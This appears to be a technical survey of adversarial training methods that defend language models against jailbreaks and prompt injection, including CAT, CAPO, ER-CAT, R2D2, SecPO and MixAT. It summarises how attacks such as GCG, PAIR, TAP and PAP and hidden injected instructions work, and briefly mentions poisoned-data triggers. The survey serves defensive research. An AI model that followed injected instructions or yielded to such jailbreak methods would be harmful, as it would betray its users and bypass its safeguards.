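# Adversarial training of language models against local and population-level worst-case attacks

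## The training objective and its two sources of error

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where an attacker can turn a correct label into a wrong one by slightly changing the pixels. With large language models, the failure at issue is giving real help with something dangerous because a user has disguised the request.

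Late in training, developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). A jailbreak is a way around those refusals. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it as transforming a prompt that the model would refuse into another prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge, now usually another language model, finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge does not look at the altered prompt, because its wording may have changed beyond recognition.

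A model can refuse most harmful requests when they are asked plainly and still answer them when they are disguised. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 40 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 15% of them when asked plainly, and to every one of them under at least one attack in the suite. The problem does not seem confined to weak or small models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that one family of attacks had some success on all of them. It found no link between a model's size and its robustness.

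The simplest remedy is to collect known jailbreaks, pair each with a refusal, and train on the pairs. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a fixed collection does not adapt as the model changes. Their form of adversarial training runs a new attack against the current model at every step.

Current research takes two approaches. Some methods search harder for the worst alteration near each training prompt. The clearest example is MixAT, which combines rewritten text with small shifts in the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Other methods widen the set of training prompts until it resembles the whole population of possible attacks, and the clearest example is DAT (Distributional Adversarial Training). Both approaches start from the same formula but address errors that arise in different parts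 of it in practice.

### The min-max objective

The formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The loss $L$ rises as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the alterations that the attacker may make; Mądry and colleagues allowed any change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The max is the inner maximisation, the search for the allowed alteration that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer average $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean of this worst-case loss over pictures and labels drawn from a distribution $q$. The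 min is training, which adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that average.

In practice, training alternates between the two searches. For each example in a batch, the trainer moves the input a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving it back whenever it leaves $\Delta$. The altered input then replaces the original, and the trainer makes one ordinary update to the parameters.

This set-up is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the search finds the true maximum and the loss there is small, then no alteration in $\Delta$ fools the network on that example, including alterations that nobody has invented yet. A defence built from a list of known attacks offers no such guarantee.

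A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and maps each token to an embedding, a long vector of numbers that the network processes. An attack can change the text itself (a discrete attack) or shift the embeddings (a continuous attack). Shifted embeddings usually match no real text, so a continuous attack requires access to the inside of the model.

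The loss changes too, because there is no single correct label. Each training item holds a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful response $\hat y$ and a safe response $y_s$. With $\hat x$ for the altered prompt that the inner maximisation returns, the adversarial part of the loss in *MIXAT* is

$$\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)$$

The term with $\hat y$, called the away loss, falls as the harmful response becomes less likely. The term with $y_s$, called the toward loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. A model that refused everything would do well on both, so most methods add a utility loss on harmless conversations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the adversarial loss as teaching the model to respond harmlessly to the most adversarial prompts, and the utility loss as preserving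 its existing abilities.

The perturbation set is where methods differ most. Dékány and colleagues write it as a slot in the formula. It can hold all rewordings of $x$, or $x$ followed by any short string of tokens, or a ball of some radius around the embeddings of $x$. The discrete attacks that researchers use most, for training or for testing, each search a particular set:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches over strings of tokens added to the end of the request, guided by the model's gradients.
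- PAIR searches over whole rewritten prompts, with an attacker language model that proposes one, sees the response and revises.
- TAP also relies on rewriting by an attacker model, but follows several branches of revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones.
- PAP searches over persuasive paraphrases of the request, built from a fixed list of 40 strategies.
- Best-of-N draws random surface variations of the request, often a thousand or more, and counts a success if any of them works.

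GCG needs the model's weights. An outsider with nothing more than a chat window or a programming interface can run the other four.

### Why a prompt is not like a picture

In the image case, the limit on $\Delta$ keeps the change small enough that the picture still shows the same thing, so the correct label stays the same. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) gives the example that changing a picture of a cat into one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because harmful output should never occur, whatever the input.

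In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, which introduces DAT, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a trigger for an undesirable response. The model should not produce the harmful response even if altering the prompt changes its meaning or leaves it meaningless. The radius of the ball around the embeddings therefore can't be interpreted as it can for images, and is just a tunable setting. Hu and colleagues set it to ten million, which is no limit in practice, and rely on the number of search steps to limit the attack.

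Rando and colleagues think this makes the problem harder, because without a bound there is no well-defined task on which to compare defences, and "harmful" has no formal definition either. Even defining an attack as "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad, since it would include asking the model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed in. They also report the opposite view, that the problem is easier because the model only has to avoid one behaviour, whereas a classifier has to give the right label in every context.

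The pessimists have the stronger argument, at least about the training objective. The guarantee of Mądry and colleagues covers only $\Delta$. For images, $\Delta$ can contain every alteration that the threat model allows, but no set of prompts small enough to search during training contains everything an attacker could type.

### Two risks and two errors

The outer average in the min-max objective runs over a distribution $q$, that is, over everything the model could meet. Nobody can compute that. Trainers have a finite set of $n$ examples and average over those. Write $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ for the local worst case, the highest loss within the perturbation set of one prompt. Hu and colleagues then distinguish two quantities:

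$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]\qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

The left one is the population robust risk and the right one the empirical robust risk. Their difference, $R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}}$, is the distribution gap.

In the proof that accompanies their method, Hu and colleagues restrict the population to natural-language pairs of a prompt and a harmful response. One can picture sampling from it as drawing a harmful response, then a prompt that would naturally go with it. A string of optimised tokens from GCG has almost no probability in this population and enters the risk only through the inner maximisation. This modelling choice is debatable, since attackers can type prompts that hardly ever occur in natural language. Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that when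 training is limited, the likely triggers matter more than the rare ones.

There is one more quantity to keep apart. The inner maximisation is a search, and searches fall short. Call the average loss that the search actually finds on the training set $R_{\text{found}}$. The full distance between what the trainer sees and what the trainer cares about then splits exactly:

$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

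The optimisation error comes from failing to find the local worst case, and it can never be negative. The approximation error comes from training on prompts that do not represent the population. Both names follow Hu and colleagues, who argue that research on language models has focused on the optimisation error and neglected the approximation error. As evidence, they cite models that refuse optimised attack strings but comply when someone rewords or translates the request.

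Work on images shows that the approximation error can be large on its own. Mądry and colleagues tested their inner search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the optimisation error was small, though they concede that it does not rule out some isolated, much worse alteration. A year later, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks with the same kind of search and compared their accuracy on training and test images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified around 90% of attacked images correctly, with little difference between the two sets. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it fitted the training set even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images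 correctly, about 50 points lower than on the training images. A better search on the training images could hardly have closed that gap.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. In their simplest model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn a classifier that errs on at most 1% of unaltered points, but learning one that also withstands perturbations of a fixed size takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the training algorithm. With 10,000 dimensions, that is roughly a hundred times as much data, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues cite this result as one reason to expect a distribution gap in language models. It is only suggestive there, because a theorem about two Gaussian classes doesn't establish how many prompts a chat model needs. Their other reason, that a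 small dataset can hardly cover the variety of open-ended language, seems more direct.

Optimisation error also occurs with text, so language-model trainers face both sources of error. Rando and colleagues note that gradients give less guidance when the input consists of discrete tokens, and that human attackers still beat automated searches at finding the worst inputs.

Which of the two errors a failure counts toward also depends on the perturbation set $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ contains only shifts of the embeddings, a reworded request is a new prompt, and a failure on it adds to the approximation error. If $\Delta$ contains rewordings, the same failure is a local worst case that the search missed. Two methods can therefore address the same weakness even though it counts as a different error in each.

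### Ten ways of asking

Suppose there are exactly ten prompts that make a harmful request, all equally likely, and two of them are in the training set. The loss for a prompt is 1 if some attack in its perturbation set obtains a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. After training, the model resists every local attack on the two training prompts but fails on six of the other eight.

The empirical failure rate is 0 out of 2 (0%), and the population failure rate is 6 out of 10 (60%). If the trainer spends ten times the computation on the inner maximisation around the two training prompts, the search finds no failures and neither rate changes, because the model already resists everything in those two sets. The trainer can find the six failures only by including the eight missing prompts.

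A stronger search does help when the original search missed an attack. Suppose the original search reported no failures, although a successful attack existed near one of the two training prompts. The reported failure rate is still 0%, but the true empirical rate is 50% and the population rate is 70%. A stronger search finds that attack, and training can then remove it. If it does and nothing else changes, the population rate falls to 60% and stays there.

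That 60% is an average of ten local worst cases. The worst case across the population is higher, because an attacker who knew which six ways work would succeed every time. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) partly accounts for such an attacker by using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. People unfortunately use "population-level worst case" both for this and for an average of local worst cases over one fixed distribution.

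The example also holds the model fixed while the search improves, but in real training an update made on two prompts changes the model's behaviour on the other eight as well. How much of the robustness carries over has to be measured, and results from an early model give some idea. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, proposed an adversarial training method for refusals and used it to train a model, R2D2, on GCG suffixes. When Dékány and colleagues attacked R2D2 on their 40 requests, GCG's success rate was 0%, compared with 85% on the same base model without the defence. PAIR's fell from 97.5% to 7.5% and TAP's from 85% to 15%, although neither attack was used in training. PAP's fell only from 87.5% to 65%. Some of the carry-over came from refusing too much, since R2D2 complied with only 30% of a set of simple harmless requests.

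## Finding the local worst case: continuous and discrete attacks during training

Adversarial training repeats the inner maximisation as the model changes, so the attack has to be fast. Continuous attacks need much less compute than discrete ones because gradients guide a search through embeddings better than a search through text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model to attack one prompt with R2D2's method, and 20 with their own.

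Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses only continuous attacks, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could type.

### Continuous adversarial training step by step

CAT takes its harmful prompts and responses from HarmBench's training data and pairs each with the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that." For each harmful prompt $x$ with harmful response $\hat y$, the trainer does the following:

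1. Embed the prompt. Its $n$ tokens become $n$ vectors, $e(x)=(e_1,\dots,e_n)$, and the attack adds a shift $\delta_i$ to each of them.
2. Take a step of size $\alpha$ that makes the harmful response more likely:
$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta)\big)$$
3. Project back into the ball. Any shift longer than the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks to that length:
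$$\delta_i\leftarrow\delta_i\cdot\min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\big)$$
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all, then update the model on the shifted prompt.

CAT's attack, like GCG, targets one particular harmful response, whereas the usual attack on an image succeeds with any wrong label. An attack could instead make the refusal less likely, which Xhonneux and colleagues left for future work.

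The radius limits how far each vector can move, as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It is 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For the two smallest models, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, the paper's main text gives 0.1 and its appendix gives 0.3.

With $\delta^*$ for the shift after ten steps, $y_s$ for the refusal and $D_u$ for a set of ordinary conversations, the model update minimises

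$$\mathbb E_{(x,\hat y,y_s)}\Big[\tfrac12\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\tfrac12\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_s\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}\Big]\;-\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_u}\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The training data contain seven harmless conversations for every harmful prompt.

The away term is the logarithm of a probability, so it has no lower limit. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore chose a cut-off for each loss, −5 for away and 0.5 for toward, below which the loss is nearly flat and hardly affects training. (The formula in their main text has the inequality reversed, which would flatten the loss while it was still high. The appendix describes the version that makes sense.) HarmBench had used a different away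 term, $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid\cdot))$, which levels off by itself once the harmful response is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this term but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and reasonably useful.

### CAPO and latent adversarial training

The same authors proposed a second method, CAPO, which needs no harmless conversations. It keeps CAT's attack and changes the loss to one from preference training, where a model learns to prefer one response to another without moving far from a frozen copy of itself. Write $p_0$ for the frozen original model and define

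$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

CAPO minimises $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. For Gemma, $\beta=0.25$, so the target for $h$ is 2. At this target, the trained model under attack favours the refusal over the harmful response about 7.4 times as strongly ($e^2$) as the original model did without an attack. The loss is lowest there, so training doesn't push $h$ higher, whereas CAT's away term needs a cut-off to limit how far it pushes.

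The attack appears only in the numerators. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when they also attacked the frozen model's input. They guess that the frozen model's probabilities on the plain prompt are roughly the desirable ones. A very similar choice matters in SecPO, discussed below.

They tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR). The table gives the ASR in percent for the three models with clear figures for both methods.

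| Model | Attack | Undefended | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | GCG | 70 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2B | PAIR | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GCG | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | PAIR | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 87.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 90 | 77.5 | 7.5 |

CAT worked well against GCG on all three models. Against PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, it didn't help Phi-3-mini and helped Mistral only a little. CAPO did much better against PAIR, though some of its improvement on Mistral came from refusing too much. Mistral answered about 64% of a set of simple harmless requests after CAPO training and all of them after CAT training.

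Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. The prompt passes through the first few layers normally, the attack shifts the resulting hidden vectors, and the remaining layers process the shifted version. CAT is the special case in which the attack comes before the first layer. The motivation for LAT is that hidden layers may represent meaning more directly than embeddings do, so a small shift there could correspond to a larger change in the text. Casper and colleagues developed LAT at about the same time as CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the LAT attack as making the desired output less likely without targeting a particular harmful response. For text generation, Casper and colleagues found that LAT sometimes helped a model forget triggers planted by poisoned training data.

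### Why vectors that match no text could help

The min-max guarantee is of little use here, because CAT's perturbation set contains almost none of the relevant text attacks. A ball with a radius of 5% of a typical embedding's length rarely contains another token's vector. Perturbations within the ball also keep the number of vectors fixed, so a prompt with an added suffix lies outside the set at any radius. Any protection CAT gives against text attacks must therefore come from generalisation beyond this set.

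The best evidence that the attack helps comes from a control experiment in which Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the same preference loss but no attack. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. Training on harmful requests paired with refusals was therefore not enough to protect the models against GCG.

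A more exact search inside the ball seems to add little. Training with a single step as large as the radius reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for training with ten small steps. This result covers only one model and one attack, but it suggests that optimisation error inside CAT's ball was not the main problem.

The CAT paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG, across versions of Gemma trained with different settings. This is limited evidence that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to discrete ones. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size produces with four data points, and the comparison covers only GCG, which CAT handles well anyway. PAIR's 77.5% success rate against Mistral shows that robustness to embedding perturbations inside the ball need not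 carry over to rewritten prompts.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical account of how continuous adversarial training works. It replaces the language model with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

In Fu and Wang's setup, a prompt is a list of $N$ solved examples followed by a question. Each example pairs a random vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i=w^\top x_i$. The hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to the question. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Fu and Wang put a trainable embedding matrix $W$ in front of it to create an embedding space to attack.

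There are two attacks. In training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$, as in CAT. In testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$, before the embedding. This second attack stands in for a jailbreak suffix. The theorem concerns the model's average squared error under the test attack, $R$, after training against the other one:

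$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so for a given matrix a larger radius gives a smaller bound. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

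### What the linear setting leaves unproved

That conclusion seems too strong, even within the toy setting. In the proof, the final $O(1)$ term is the average squared size of the correct answer. A model that always answered zero would do at least as well, so the bound never drops below the error of a useless model. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's answer also goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, if the embedding matrix stays the same. An attacker cannot manipulate a model that ignores its prompt. The bound is therefore compatible with training that makes the model robust by making it useless, much as a chat model could become robust by refusing everything.

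The embedding matrix is another difficulty because it is trained too. If $\varepsilon$ and the whole matrix both double, the numerator and denominator of the first term each grow by a factor of 16, so the term stays the same. A larger radius helps only if the embeddings don't grow along with it, and the theorem does not show how a larger radius affects them.

To make a solution possible, the proof also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself, and it starts from a particular symmetric initialisation. These simplifications are common in this kind of theory, and they matter less than the difference between the test attack and a real jailbreak. The test attack shifts numbers continuously, whereas a GCG suffix consists of whole tokens and PAIR changes the entire prompt. The theoretical model has no equivalent of paraphrasing, which is where CAT did worst.

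The analysis does provide a tractable example in which training on perturbed embeddings changes how the model responds to perturbed inputs. It also led to a concrete proposal.

### ER-CAT

The bound gets worse when some singular values are very large or the smallest is very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their spread to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

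Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value, and ER stands for "embedding-regularized". They trained six models with CAT and with ER-CAT and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, scoring five responses to each attack. They measured usefulness by win rate, the share of ordinary requests on which a judge model rates the trained model's answer above that of an older reference model. The table shows this win rate and the success rates of two of the six attacks, all in percent.

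| Model | Win rate, undefended | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
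| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Fu and Wang describe this as a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, and on some models it is. Llama-2 loses less than two points of win rate, while PAIR's success rate falls by two thirds. Vicuna recovers most of its lost usefulness, although PAIR succeeds twice as often. But no model improves on all three measures. Llama-3.1 loses 16 points of win rate and gains only about one point of robustness against each of the two attacks. BEAST, another suffix attack, succeeds more often against it, at 9.0% compared with 4.4%.

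It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty. The adversarial loss has a weight of 0.5 in the CAT runs and 0.1 in the ER-CAT runs. Weakening this loss should by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. When Fu and Wang varied the penalty's coefficient between 0.2 and 1.0, usefulness and robustness changed without a clear trend. They suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hides the effect. A run of plain CAT at the lower weight would have been more informative.

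### Discrete attacks in the loop

R2D2 trains directly on text attacks. Running GCG in full can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one prompt, so R2D2 instead refreshes its suffixes periodically during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that each refresh takes five GCG steps, and each step evaluates about 500 candidate suffixes. The objective is essentially the same as CAT's, apart from this search and the form of the away term.

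R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it trained on, but its resistance to PAIR is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues give PAIR's success rate as 40% in their text and 60% in their table, while Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5%. R2D2 also picked up the phrasing of its training data, which GCG leaves unchanged because it searches only over suffixes. The model refused requests worded as commands, including harmless ones, and answered some harmful requests when they were phrased more politely.

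Searching over whole rewritten texts avoids that limitation, and by 2026 language models had become cheap and fast enough to do the searching. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) uses such a search to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that the model reads for an honest user. The defended model should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instructions. The paper explicitly excludes jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

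For each training example, the search runs as follows:

1. Start eight parallel searches, each with a different wording of the hidden instruction.
2. Insert each wording into the data and run the current version of the model on it.
3. Have a judge model score, from 1 to 10, how far the response follows the hidden instruction, and suggest improvements.
4. Have an attacker model revise each wording in the light of those scores, and repeat for 30 rounds in all.

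That makes 240 attempts per example. The trainer trains the model on the highest-scoring wording, even if that wording failed as an attack. The method is PAIR with a larger budget, and running all the searches in a batch in parallel made it practical.

### The SecPO loss

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence they build on, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same ingredients as CAPO: a good response $y_w$ that answers the user, a bad response $y_l$ that follows the injection, and a frozen original model $p_0$. DPO computes the frozen model's preference on the injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$, where the frozen model often prefers the bad response because it is undefended. DPO therefore keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

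The remedy is to show the frozen model the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$, without the injection:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The argument for the change starts from an ideal defended model, which would respond to an injected input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but the clean input is available during training, so the trainer can run the original model on it to find out how the ideal model would behave.

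For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction but with different strength. Suppose the frozen model favours the good response by 10 (in log-probability) on the clean input and the bad one by 10 on the injected input, while the model in training now favours neither on the injected input. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO applies a weight of 0.27, because it compares the model with the frozen model's behaviour on the injected input, and the model has improved on that by 10. SecPO compares it with the frozen model's behaviour on the clean input, which it still falls short of by 10, and applies a weight of 0.73. SecPO therefore gives more weight than DPO to examples where the injection strongly sways the frozen model.

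CAPO had already made this choice in 2024 by not applying its attack to the frozen model's input, but Chen and colleagues give a better reason for it. Their reason fits prompt injection particularly well, because the original model behaves correctly on a clean input. In a jailbreak, the prompt is a harmful request even without the attack, and the original model may not refuse it.

### Separating the search from the loss

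The main result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to carry out everyday office tasks. An attack that evolves its injections had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. It succeeded on 81.3% of the pairs with the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. All three models also had a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request.

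For SecPO, Chen and colleagues ran the full search once, against the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and trained Qwen on the saved injections rather than attacking Qwen during training. This counts as training on a fixed collection of attacks under Xhonneux and colleagues' definition. It still worked, which suggests that models can learn something from well-optimised injections that is not specific to the model they were found on.

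To separate the effect of the search from that of the loss, Chen and colleagues used SEP, a set of instruction-following tasks with injected instructions, and three attacks not used in training. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example. PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, had ten. Success rates are in percent.

| Model | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With adversarial training and the SecPO loss |
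|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

On Llama, where the search ran against the model being trained, adversarial training helped somewhat more than the new loss. It cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.7 to 4.0, and the new loss then cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.4. On Qwen, with saved injections, the loss mattered more against Genetic and TAP, and the training data mattered more against PISmith. Both clearly help, but the comparison has no column for the new loss without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the loss achieves alone. It also doesn't cover AgentDojo, so we can't tell how much each contributed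 to the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% there.

### A contrary result on continuous attacks

Before settling on the text search, Chen and colleagues tried an alternative that needed less compute, but it failed (Appendix C.3). Each training example already contained an injection in ordinary text. They added ten vectors to it, placed in random gaps in the injection, between two sentences, or at its end. They started the vectors from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of" and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps to make the bad response more likely, which gave six configurations in all. They then trained the model on the result with the DPO loss.

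On SEP, attacks succeeded against the six models between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on the text injections alone. Ten steps gave lower success rates than five for every placement. With the vectors between sentences, ten steps lowered the success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

This result is compatible with the results for CAT because the two experiments made different comparisons. Xhonneux and colleagues compared continuous attacks with no attack and found a large benefit. Chen and colleagues compared text attacks plus continuous ones with text attacks alone. Continuous attacks could easily be better than no attack without adding anything to text attacks.

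The success rates are also a weak measure because they come from SEP's static attacks, which insert the injection through six fixed templates. The baseline was trained on similar injections, and at 1.8% it had little room to improve. Low static rates are also very little evidence of robustness to a determined attacker. Meta-SecAlign had an attack success rate of 1.8% on the same static test, but the Genetic attack succeeded against it 89.1% of the time. Training with a continuous attack could in principle improve resistance to such searches while making the static rate slightly worse.

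Prompt injection is probably a harder case for continuous attacks than jailbreaking. A model can give the same short refusal to any perturbed jailbreak, but under an injection it has to keep reading the surrounding data and answer the user properly. Training on strange vectors inserted into that data can interfere with this skill. The drop in MMLU-Pro is consistent with this explanation, though it could also come from poorly chosen settings. CAT also uses a different perturbation set, moving the prompt's own embeddings within a small ball rather than adding vectors.

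So the result does not carry over to jailbreaks as it stands. It is consistent with CAT's weakness against PAIR, which rewords the whole prompt. Training on embedding shifts gave little protection against PAIR on two of the three models. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks would start from already rewritten prompts and test whether adding continuous shifts helps. MixAT does this and finds that the shifts help.

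## Combining rewritten prompts with continuous perturbations: MixAT

MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, runs CAT's continuous attack, but about half the time it starts from a rewritten version of the harmful request. CAT did poorly against rewritten prompts, so MixAT moves the attack to the region where they lie. It rewrites requests with PAP, which takes little compute because, unlike PAIR and TAP, it doesn't refine its text against the target model.

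### One training step

MixAT takes its harmful requests, its fixed refusal and its loss from CAT. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Choose the seed prompts. With probability $\alpha$, replace the harmful requests with PAP paraphrases, picking the strategies at random. Otherwise, keep the plain requests. The default $\alpha$ is 0.5.
2. Run CAT's attack around the seed prompts, with ten steps and a radius of 0.075.
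3. Update the model on the shifted seed prompts and on ordinary conversations.

MixAT makes two passes through the training data, compared with CAT's five. It trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's original weights, which stay fixed.

Only step 2 is an inner maximisation. The paraphrase in step 1 is a random draw, so the trainer never looks for the worst one. For the batches with paraphrases, training therefore reduces the left-hand side of

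$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim \text{PAP}(x)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x'+\delta)\Big]\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\text{PAP}(x)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x'+\delta)$$

while the local worst case is on the right. The two can be far apart. Suppose there is one paraphrase for each of PAP's 40 strategies, and the continuous attack succeeds around only one of them. With a loss of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the right-hand side is 1 and the left-hand side is 0.025. Training still comes across the weak spot, but only about once in 40 draws.

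### A sum of sets or a union

Dékány and colleagues write MixAT's perturbation set as a sum. With $\mathcal R(x)$ for the paraphrases of $x$ and $B(0,\varepsilon)$ for the ball of allowed shifts, it is

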